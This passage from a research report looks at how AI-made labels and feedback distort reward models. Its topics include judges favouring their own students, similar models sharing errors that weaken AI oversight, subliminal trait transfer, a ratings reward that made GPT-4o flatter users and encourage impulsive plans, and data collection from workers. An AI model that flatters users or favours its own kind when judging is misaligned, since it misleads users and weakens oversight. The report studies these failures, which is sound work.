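The preference leakage score is the average of this bias across the two students. For example, if each teacher picks its own student 60% of the time and the other teacher picks that student 40% of the time, the score is 20%.

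The effect is strong between some pairs of models and absent between others. With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. All the large scores involved Gemini, and they were similar or larger when the student was Qwen-2.5-14B.

The researchers then varied the connection between the judges and the models that wrote the training data:

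| Link between the judge and the author of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The author had itself learned from the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and same series | 8.9% |
| Same family but a different series | 2.8% |

The result in the second row is a problem for anyone reusing public data, because the judge's influence was almost as strong after passing through an intermediate model. Leakage also rose steadily with the share of synthetic data in the training mixture, and the researchers found no safe threshold.

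One experiment is especially close to how a reward model learns. Each large model labelled which of two existing answers was better instead of writing its own, and the students learned from those pairs through DPO. The score fell to 5.2%, so labels pass on some of a judge's taste, but much less than full answers do.

The judges did no better than chance when asked to recognise their own students' text, so the bias doesn't depend on recognition. Style seems to explain part of it, since rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the GPT and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The main experiment had no human labels, so the score can't be used to tell which judge is right. But the bias does weaken some of the results from conversation logs, where GPT-4 graded small chatbots that had learned from answers by GPT-4o-mini, a model of the same family.

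### Errors that models share

Two models with no common history can still make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of this that allows for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}$$

In the simplest version, c is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If two models with that accuracy match on 91%, κ is 0.5. The version that Goel and colleagues used also takes into account the probabilities the models give to each option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

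Researchers had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others to 8,707 hard exam questions, without access to the solutions. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher the judge marked it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

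Similarity between two models also limits how much one can learn from the other's labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already specialised in the task, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose 7.4 points from 75.1%, passing that of their teachers, which had started only 4.1 points ahead. The larger models gained more when their mistakes differed from their teachers'. The correlation between gain and similarity was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy.

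Among 130 models from different developers, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, adding more AI judges will bring less independent information. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and correlations, and the researchers say they can't yet show that similarity itself causes the bias.

In the theory of repeated training, shared errors like these are the kind that more labels don't average out.

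### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported a stranger kind of transfer, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a hidden instruction to love cats, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They removed any output that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then said "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably when teacher and student started from the same base model, and the researchers' mathematical explanation depended on that shared starting point.

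Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original model unchanged and training a small addition to it, whose size is set by a number called the rank. With 10,000 lists of numbers per teacher, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the standing instructions that chatbots receive before a conversation. A student trained on data from a teacher with a preference for wolves, under instructions describing the student as ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers under the same instructions, but in about 1% under instructions describing it as Qwen.

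Later findings differ on how general the effect is. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common and found that traits could pass without a shared starting point, training data, size or design, which goes against the original explanation. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found transfer between different models, but much weaker than within one model.

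Most of these experiments use planted preferences for particular animals, so they don't show that ordinary AI labels pass on anything harmful. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which traits survived accurate paraphrasing, and others that extend the effect to the selection of preference data. A developer who reads through a recycled dataset and removes everything objectionable may therefore still train on a trace of the model that produced it.

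### Repeated loops

These biases could grow if a model trained on AI labels then labels the data for the next round of training. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built such a loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first trained a 70-billion-parameter model on a few thousand human-written conversations and examples of grading. The model then wrote several answers to each new request and scored them out of five, and the researchers used the highest- and lowest-scored answers as a preference pair for DPO. They repeated the process with the improved model.

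Two rounds of self-training raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge, from 9.9% to 15.4% and then to 20.4%. Agreement between its scores and human rankings rose from 79% to 82%. But its answers more than doubled in length, and AI judges tend to favour long answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) addressed these problems by controlling for length and by having the model judge the quality of its own judgements. Over four rounds, a smaller model's win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

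Four rounds are too few to reveal slow decay, and the judge in both papers was another AI system. Liu and colleagues ran a longer comparison as part of their work on data quality. They repeated their eight rounds of filtering with models alone, and tested the resulting reward models on public benchmarks:

| Round | No filtering | Models only | Human guidance | Human guidance and swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
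| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| 2 | 71.5 | 72.5 | 74.5 | 77.5 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 82.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The models-only runs did not collapse, but they improved slowly and their scores never passed 75. The researchers describe the benefit of human guidance as eight to nine points, which includes the gain from swapped labels. The benefit is about five points when only the filters are compared. The true benefit may be larger, because the reward model that did the filtering in the models-only runs had learned from human-guided labels.

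Results are worse when a model is repeatedly trained on its own text and nobody selects the best outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an experiment in which Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model on its own output. The model's error on real text rose, then settled at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. Later generations also produced text that the original would never have written. This result counts as collapse under only some definitions of the term.

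### One round at large scale

Other forecasts predict collapse after a single round of training on synthetic text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* tested this by training more than 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the synthetic text, either by rewriting existing web pages or by writing textbook chapters from keywords and outlines.

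Training on rewritten pages alone was not clearly better or worse than training on the original web text. A mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text was much better, and with a lot of data it reached the same error five to ten times faster. Training on textbooks alone gave notably higher error. A mixture with one-third textbooks did better than plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds textbooks remained worse.

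The difference may arise because the rewritten pages kept what people had written, while the textbooks had to draw on what the generating model already knew. This fits the theoretical point that model-made data adds no new information. At the scales tested, the results contradict forecasts that any substantial share of synthetic text does harm. However, the experiments covered only one generation, used unfiltered web text (so rewriting may have helped partly by cleaning it), and trained models to predict text. Models trained to judge text could suffer more, since a wrong label teaches a reward model the reverse of what a person wanted.

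### What breaks the circle

Fresh human labels have the strongest experimental support. In the Skywork experiments, people checked perhaps one pair in 250, and their labels improved the selection of the rest. Driss and colleagues got a similar effect from a few thousand trusted comparisons. As in ordinary RLHF, the labels have to cover the policy's current outputs. Human labels lose independence when annotators rely on chatbots. The Skywork team forbade annotators from relying on them fully, but the models that did the checking still influenced the final labels.

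Independent judges can replace some of this work. Leakage almost disappeared when the judge belonged to a different series from the model that wrote the training data, and students gained most from teachers whose mistakes differed from theirs. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) studied hidden transfer in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. A student trained on random noise could inherit its teacher's skill if the two had the same starting point, but when several teachers taught it together, their hidden signals cancelled out.

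True independence is hard to ensure, though. Two companies' models may have learned from the same public datasets, and developers rarely disclose their training data. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, instructing the judge to be fair didn't help. Their most effective remedy was to correct the judge's scores using a separate set of examples, which cut the measured bias from 17.8 to 7.3. They measured bias as the judge's rate of wrongly choosing its student's answer minus its rate of wrongly choosing the other answer, using human labels to determine which choices were wrong.

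The third remedy is a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as running code against tests or comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution. Reward models now learn from such checks too. In *RM-OPD* (2026), an automatic verifier had checked 24,277 of the 25,000 maths pairs in the training pool. Developers make code pairs by putting a bug into a working program, so the original is known to be better. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* trains on a dataset of this kind, which leaves out comments about errors so that a reward model can't identify the broken version from its style.

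A formal proof is written entirely in a language that a computer can check, and the checker accepts it only if each step follows from earlier ones. The checker has no preferences for a model to learn, so the same model can write thousands of attempts and train on the checker's results rather than on its own judgments.

Preference leakage was lowest on mathematical questions, which supports relying on such checks. It was more obvious in programming and writing, among other subjects. The judges in that experiment read the code without running it, which may explain the result for programming, where tests exist. Checks also cover only what they measure. Code can pass every test and still be unreadable or insecure, and a proof checker confirms that a theorem follows as written, but not that it is the theorem the mathematician meant to state.

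Many requests have no such check. No program can test whether a letter of condolence has the right tone, a story is moving or a piece of advice was kind. Language models classified about a quarter of the Skywork pairs as subjective, and models working alone did worst on these. Liu and colleagues report that trained annotators often couldn't say with confidence which answer in such a pair was better either, and that these pairs were put last in the queue or thrown out.

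## Companies that record work and conversations: what has been observed

Companies still need people's judgement for requests that no program can check. They have a lot of it available from users, who react to chatbots, and from employees and contractors, who do the kind of work that AI companies want to automate. Since 2025, several companies have begun to use or collect more records of these reactions and this work.

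News reports usually say that such data will "train AI", but a company may only test a model on it. The company may also train a policy to imitate what people did, which needs no reward model, or train a reward model on people's judgements of outputs. Most companies haven't said which they did, though imitation is more likely. OpenAI has described using users' ratings as a reward, and it had to withdraw the resulting model.

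### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring an older version on Monday.

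In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the failure to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not allowing for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gave more detail. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and newer data. One change was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

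OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It wrote that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI didn't publish the weights of its signals, but a made-up example shows how changes that pass their own tests can do harm together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one. The ratings signal scores the flattering answer 0.6 higher, and so does another new signal. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and each new signal a weight of 0.3, the honest answer's lead is

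$$0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.12$$

with one new signal, and

$$0.3 - 2 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 = -0.06$$

with both. Training with either signal alone still favours honesty, while training with both favours flattery.

OpenAI probably used a reward model to predict how users would rate the new answers the policy wrote during training, though it didn't use that term in either account.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. If ratings favour flattery, the trial had the same bias as the reward. Ziegler and colleagues described this problem in cases where the same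 labellers train and grade a model.

It is unclear how new the ratings signal was. In its first account, OpenAI wrote that it teaches its models with user signals such as thumbs ratings, as if this were normal practice, but in its second it described the ratings reward as new in the update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, believed the company had never trained on such ratings before. He called it risky to use thumbs-up data at all, because he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

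OpenAI also did not publish a comparison with a version of the update without the ratings signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy that signal caused. Han and colleagues' randomised experiment with hearts is better evidence that such a reward changes how a chatbot behaves towards users.

OpenAI said ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it did not promise to stop using them. It said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when trial results looked good. Long-term satisfaction is much harder to record, though. A user can click thumbs-up seconds after reading advice to quit a job, long before learning whether the advice was good.

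### Meta's recording of office work

Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI laboratory, said in 2024 that no pool of really valuable data for AI agents was "just sitting around anywhere". Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* recalled the remark when Meta began to create such a pool. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and they need data on how people get things done on a computer. Almost nobody has kept a record of the clicks that produced the world's many finished documents.

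In April 2026, Meta told staff about software called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), it records US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and takes occasional screenshots. Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* adds that it covers temporary and contract staff, and monitors programs including Gmail, a code editor and Meta's internal AI assistant.

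The stated purpose was to make Meta's models better at ordinary actions such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. This describes imitation learning. A developer can cut a recording into examples that pair each screen with the action the person took next, then train a policy to predict that action without anyone having to judge whether it was good.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, suggested another use in a separate memo. He wanted agents to do most of the work while people directed and reviewed them, and he wanted the agents to see automatically where people had felt the need to step in. These interventions show how people judged the agents' work. When an employee rewrites an agent's draft, the two versions form a preference pair. Bosworth didn't explain how Meta would train its agents, and a spokesperson confirmed only that MCI data would be among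 the inputs.

Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters in late May that MCI was collecting data from more than 200 apps and websites. One employee had analysed the log files using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and others had repeated the analysis. She found that MCI also had access to code changes, web addresses and copied text, and stored them without encryption. She thought the data would let a model learn not only how to click a menu item, but also which one to choose and what to do next. A Meta spokesperson called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to address questions about her claims.

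Employees objected from the start. When one asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that nobody could opt out on a work laptop. Meta relaxed the policy somewhat on 2 June. Allwork.Space's *Meta Scales Back Employee Tracking Plan After Internal Backlash* (2026) describes a memo that let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions.

The data then leaked inside the company. According to Paul and Singh, all Meta staff could access it, including private conversations and information about employees' performance. Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach* dates the discovery of the leak to 18 June, and reports that engineers installed a fix within four hours but that it failed to secure the data. Meta announced on 22 June that it would pause the programme, and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly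 accessed the data.

Meta's programme was still suspended in mid-September, when Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against it. Meta said participation would be optional if the programme restarted. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) had found no more recent update by late October.

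It is not publicly known whether Meta used the two months of recordings to train a model. Stephane Kasriel, the Meta vice president who wrote the June memo, said the company had gathered enough data to assess the tool's long-term value, which suggests Meta was still finding out whether the recordings were useful. Business Standard reported that Meta had not explained how it used them, and Token Runner found that published accounts contradicted one another.

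### Files from contractors' past jobs

In January 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI and Handshake AI, a firm that supplies training data, were asking contractors to upload finished work from past and current jobs. Storyboard18's *OpenAI reportedly requests contractors upload past professional work data* lists Word documents, presentations, spreadsheets and code among the files. Contractors had to describe the task and supply the file itself, not a summary. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, they also supplied the original request, and OpenAI gave them a tool called Superstar Scrubbing to remove private information.

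Abdullahi (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment*, described the uploads as a way to test how well AI systems perform real tasks, while Outlook Business wrote that OpenAI would use the files to train and evaluate models. The files could serve either purpose. Suppose OpenAI gives a contractor's old request to a model and asks an expert whether the model's spreadsheet or the contractor's is better. The expert's choice provides both a test result and a preference pair that could train a reward model. OpenAI could skip the expert and assume that the contractor's file is always better, but that works only if the contractor did the job well. No public account establishes that OpenAI trained a reward model on the uploads.

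OpenAI also pays for simulated work. *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (Shopifreaks newsletter, 2026) describes a project called Stagecraft, in which Handshake AI pays 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers at least $50 an hour to simulate tasks from occupations such as soil science and commercial flying. Handshake reviews each submission twice, and OpenAI reviews it once more before using it for training.

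Companies buy new human work and judgement on a much larger scale than this. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. At that rate, Mercor spends in under two weeks what Leike and colleagues thought it would cost to annotate the world's films. Developers evidently think they still need new human work in addition to the records they already have.

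### Cameras on manual workers

Robot developers are short of footage of skilled hands at work, and companies in India have begun to collect it with head-mounted cameras. Some of this work is openly paid, and Sify reports a rate of about 250 rupees (roughly $3) an hour for doing household chores on camera. At that rate, the 3,400 hours of footage used for Robo-Dopamine would cost about $10,000 in wages. The newspaper Dawn describes a woman who sends her recordings to the data company Objectways through an app that blares "hands not detected" when she films badly.

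Other footage shows factory workers doing their usual jobs. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) estimates that thousands of them wear cameras, and that AI companies buy the data. Two teenagers founded one supplier, Egolab.AI, in January 2026, and its own documents describe collecting first-person video from factory workers. The Wire's *Told to train AI models, Indian workers fought back* draws on interviews with 20 workers at two factories near Delhi who had to wear the company's cameras without being told why. A worker quoted in Scroll.in's *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* said that executives wanted to know what people did during their shifts and for how long.

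According to eWeek's *Singapore's Robot Boom Has a Worker Data Problem*, robot developers need this kind of footage for vision-language-action models. These models take a camera image and an instruction and produce a robot's movements, so the footage gives them something to imitate. It is less suitable for a reward model, because the app's alarm checks whether the hands are visible, not whether the shirt was folded properly, and experienced workers rarely fail. Liang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both found that robot reward models needed to learn from failed attempts.

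### Consent, confidentiality and replacement

The law on recording employees depends heavily on where they work. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that US federal law does not limit it, and that state laws at most require employers to tell workers. Valerio De Stefano of York University in Toronto said that European law would probably prohibit it. TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes* notes that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, rarely treats employees' consent as freely given.

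Meta installed MCI only in the United States, but it told staff that the software would also capture messages that colleagues abroad sent to US employees. It also said that it separated the data from employees' identities, so it could not meet European law's requirement to find or delete one person's records. Kleanthi Sardeli of NOYB, a privacy group, told Paul and Sterling that people wrote those messages to do their jobs, and that using them to train AI is incompatible with that purpose. Meta answered that it had reviewed the privacy risks, would comply with the law, and was interested in how people use computers, not in what was on their screens. It told the Irish regulator that European employees' data fell outside the tool's primary purpose.

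Confidentiality is a harder problem for the uploads, because a file from an old job may belong to the former employer. Legal experts cited in Storyboard18 see a serious risk in relying on contractors to decide what is confidential. Carefully removing confidential details also makes a file less useful, since a budget without its figures shows how the spreadsheet was laid out but not whether the plan was sound.

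Meta had promised safeguards for sensitive content, but the leak made that promise hard to believe. One employee wrote in the internal discussion that thousands of staff, including the writer, had opened tax and medical information on their work computers. The controls that Meta added in June would have protected some of this information, but they would also make the data less complete. Employees would pause the recording for their most sensitive tasks, and an optional programme would record only volunteers. A model trained on the remaining data would learn little about the awkward parts of office work.

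Many workers also fear that they are training their replacements. Meta announced that it would cut about 10% of its staff, roughly 8,000 people, in the same week it launched MCI. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, has called the change in human work a natural evolution. The economist Daron Acemoglu replied that AI will replace many more people than companies employ to train it, and that this is the purpose of automation. Indian factory workers have voiced the same fear. According to GoodElectronics' *Indian factory workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, many did not fully understand that their employers could sell the recordings, and the factories were paid for them.

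### What these records could teach a reward model

The four kinds of record differ in whether they contain a judgement at all.

| Record | Judgement it contains | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT ratings | A user's immediate reaction to an answer | Reward signal for GPT-4o |
| Meta's recordings | Possibly an employee's correction of an agent | None confirmed |
| Contractors' files | None, until somebody compares the file with another | Testing, and in some accounts training |
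| Head-camera video | None, unless somebody marks the result | Sale to robot developers |

Recordings of office work might yield more judgements than the table suggests. Kayne McGladrey, a senior member of the engineering association IEEE, told TechTarget that human data captures how people respond to unexpected events, such as a window moving, and that synthetic data doesn't. Recordings also capture people undoing their work. An accountant who types a formula, looks at the result and deletes it has probably rejected it, but she may just have typed it in the wrong cell, and the recording wouldn't show which.

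The public accounts of these four cases can show what each company collected and what it said about its plans. They can't show that the data improved a reward model, because none of the accounts includes a controlled comparison.

The press also hears about some outcomes more than others, because petitions, leaks and withdrawn updates make news, while a company whose users' ratings improved its chatbot has little reason to explain how. The GPT-4o episode therefore shows that a ratings reward can contribute to a serious failure in a product with 500 million weekly users, but not how often such rewards work well. Meta could learn more by training one reward model with employees' interventions and one without, then asking other employees to compare the work of agents trained with each.

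## Observations of AI output in the sources of human data

Ratings, forum votes and office recordings are valuable to a developer because people produced them. AI systems can make these sources less useful in three ways. AI-written text can get mixed in with text that people wrote. People may stop asking and answering questions in public, which reduces the supply of new votes. And people who still supply judgements may have a chatbot do the work or may adopt its preferences.

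### AI-written text on the web

Common Crawl is a public archive that copies much of the web about once a month, and developers train language models on it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) samples 5.1 million pages from the 71 copies made between January 2019 and August 2026, and estimates that 24% of pages in the latest copy contain text that a language model wrote or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. A page counts even if a person wrote it and a model only revised it, so the share of AI-written words could be quite different.

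| Part of the web | Pages with AI-written or AI-edited text, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pages only in English | 32.8% |
| Pages with no English | 17.0% |
| Addresses ending in .com | 29.5% |
| Addresses ending in .org | 14.6% |
| Addresses ending in .edu | 6.1% |
| Addresses ending in .gov | 5.8% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |

A site is central if many well-linked sites link to it. The most central of the six groups has about 900 sites, including WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. Sites such as a Swedish rabbit breeder's and a Louisville dog-walking service's are near the other end. The two least central groups account for about four-fifths of the growth in AI text. A developer who gathers text only from well-linked sites gets much less AI text, but also loses most of the web's small and personal sites.

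### How far to trust the detectors

These figures depend on software that guesses whether a model wrote a text. A detector wrongly flags some human text, at a rate f, and catches only a share s of the AI text. If θ is the true share of AI pages, then

$$\text{flagged share} = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{s - f}$$

Visokay and colleagues measured the false positive rate, f, on pages from before 2022, where almost any flag had to be a mistake. They had set their main detector, Open Pangram, to flag only 1% of human text in standard tests, but it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from that period and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. They measured s, the share of AI text a detector catches, on text known to come from language models. Open Pangram caught about 72.5% of fully AI-written English text, but only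 36% of AI text in other languages.

If the detector flags 27% of English pages, the true share at these error rates is (0.27 − 0.045)/(0.725 − 0.045), or 33%. But s, the share of AI text the detector catches, ranged from 66% to 100% across the English test collections, which would give true shares of 37% and 24%. The researchers' statistical model adds a second detector that works differently, and assumes that the two make their mistakes independently. This held for human text, where both detectors flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. On AI text they tended to miss the same passages, which makes the model's estimate too low.

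*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that Open Pangram flagged only 10% of 10,000 English-language pages that Common Crawl collected in July 2026. That figure isn't corrected for the detector's errors, but the correction explains little of the gap between 10% and 33%. The detector flagged about 1% of the study's .com pages from 2021. If that is its false positive rate and it catches 72.5% of AI pages, the corrected share would be about 13%. For the true share to be 33%, the detector would have to have caught only about 28% of AI pages. That could happen if the study used a stricter threshold, which would produce fewer false positives but miss more AI pages. For now, the safest estimate is that between a tenth and a third of English pages contain AI text.

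Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing in more than a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release. They report that only 10% to 15% of pages in each sample carry a publication date in their code, which makes that figure less certain.

Detectors are much better at estimating the share of AI text in a large collection than at judging one document. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of the text as AI-generated, and the author denies using AI. A developer cleaning a dataset has to judge each document. With the error rates above and a true share of 33%, dropping every flagged page would still leave a collection in which 12% of pages contain AI text, and about one in nine of the dropped pages would have been written by humans.

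### AI text on the forums behind preference data

Web-wide figures are a poor guide to the sites where researchers collect votes. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites estimates that models wrote about 40% of contributions on Medium and Quora, but only 2.5% of Reddit posts between January 2022 and July 2024. The Reddit figure may be too high, because the detector in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024), which covers the same period, flagged about 1.3% of Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release as AI-written. False positives could therefore make up around half of a 2.5% estimate.

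Preference pairs from Reddit mostly come from comments, which are harder to check for AI-written text than posts. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) used a detector that needs at least 200 characters, and found that it worked on posts but couldn't reliably recognise AI-written comments. Posts from 2024–25 scored almost the same as posts from 2021–22. Comments did too, but that is weak evidence because the detector is unreliable on them.

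Stack Exchange, the source of the 15 million pairs in WorldPM, has banned AI-generated answers on many of its boards. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) compared answers before and after such bans, counting an answer as AI-written if a detector put the likelihood above 90%. The bans significantly lowered the share of AI-written answers but didn't eliminate them. *SOGPTSpotter* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for ChatGPT's answers on Stack Overflow, the network's programming site. Moderators used the detector's recommendations to remove suspected ChatGPT answers.

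AI-written answers do little harm to a reward model if people judged them, since the policy's outputs are AI-written too. They do more harm when a developer assumes that a person wrote them, as Askell and colleagues did when they ranked forum comments above a model's imitations. If chatbots wrote a third of the "human" comments, a third of the pairs would compare one model with another, and the model that had posted on the forum would always be labeled the better one.

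### The decline of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow's archive contains many votes by programmers on answers to real problems, but the site now receives very few new questions. The yearly totals below come from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,184,000 |
| 2020 | 1,855,000 |
| 2022 | 1,336,000 |
| 2023 | 789,000 |
| 2024 | 399,000 |
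| 2025 | 109,000 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,000 |

KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) reports 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, compared with 109,120 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 207,169 in March 2014, the busiest month. KIberblick and another outlet both queried the site's public database, but at different times, and their monthly counts can differ a lot. For June 2026, one gives 1,076 and the other 1,705. The database also leaves out deleted questions, and older questions have had longer to be deleted, so the real fall is probably steeper.

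The best evidence that ChatGPT caused part of the fall comes from its first six months. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users couldn't officially use ChatGPT, and two were for advanced mathematics, which it did badly at the time. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by a third, from about 60,000 to 40,000. Any fall on the comparison sites probably had other causes, so the researchers estimated Stack Overflow's fall relative to those sites, which was 25% after six months and 15% on average over the period.

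This method assumes that all five sites would have followed similar trends without ChatGPT, and the researchers' checks on earlier data supported this assumption. The researchers regard the 25% estimate as a lower bound because ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the comparison sites as well.

But Stack Overflow was shrinking long before ChatGPT. Monthly questions fell by 98,000 between the 2014 peak and November 2022, nearly half of the total fall to date. The decline then became much faster. Between 2016 and 2022, the yearly total fell by about 8% a year. At that rate, 2025 would have brought about 1.04 million questions. At the faster rate of 2020–22 (15% a year), it would have brought about 820,000. The actual number was 109,000, or 10% to 13% of those projections.

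Not all of the missing questions are due to AI. Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a moderators' strike in 2023 and later changes to the site's AI policy also disrupted the figures. Many users blame the site's unfriendly treatment of newcomers, though that problem is much older than the collapse. Smaller boards also showed early signs of trouble. On the board for Ethereum, a blockchain platform, experts with at least 10,000 reputation points wrote 53.5% of accepted answers in 2020 but only 10.9% in 2022, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). The number of questions there then fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025.

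The remaining questions are also different. For *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an AI system sort 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while the share of advanced ones rose from around 13% to 53.8%. The AI system's labels could be wrong, but a separate measure of the complexity of the questions' code also rose. If these shares held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions still fell from about 180,000 in 2022 to 60,000 in 2025. New votes therefore cover far fewer questions, and few of these are the everyday requests that people now take to chatbots.

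At September 2026's rate, Stack Overflow would gain about 12,000 questions a year, many with one answer or none. By comparison, Askell and colleagues used 5.8 million pairs of answers from the whole Stack Exchange network. Reddit has fared better. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* rules out a fall of 8.3% or more in help-seeking in Reddit's question-and-answer communities, relative to its other communities. But votes from Reddit produced weaker reward models than votes from Stack Exchange.

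### Records of work that agents do

Office records may change in a similar way. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of the developers in its annual survey used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The respondents chose to take the survey, and the figures do not distinguish developers who used a tool once from those who use one all day. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much recorded office work AI agents now do.

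An employee might ask an agent for a budget, glance at the result and send it to her manager. The file would carry her name, but a recording of her screen would show only a short request, a pause and a click. A policy trained to imitate her files would imitate the agent. Programs such as Meta's, which recorded employees' use of its AI assistant along with their other work, could gradually collect fewer examples of people doing a task and more of people supervising an agent that does it.

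This partly helps in training a reward model, because her corrections are judgements of a current system's output. But if she changes nothing, she may not have read the budget, and people are likely to check less as agents improve.

### Annotators who use chatbots

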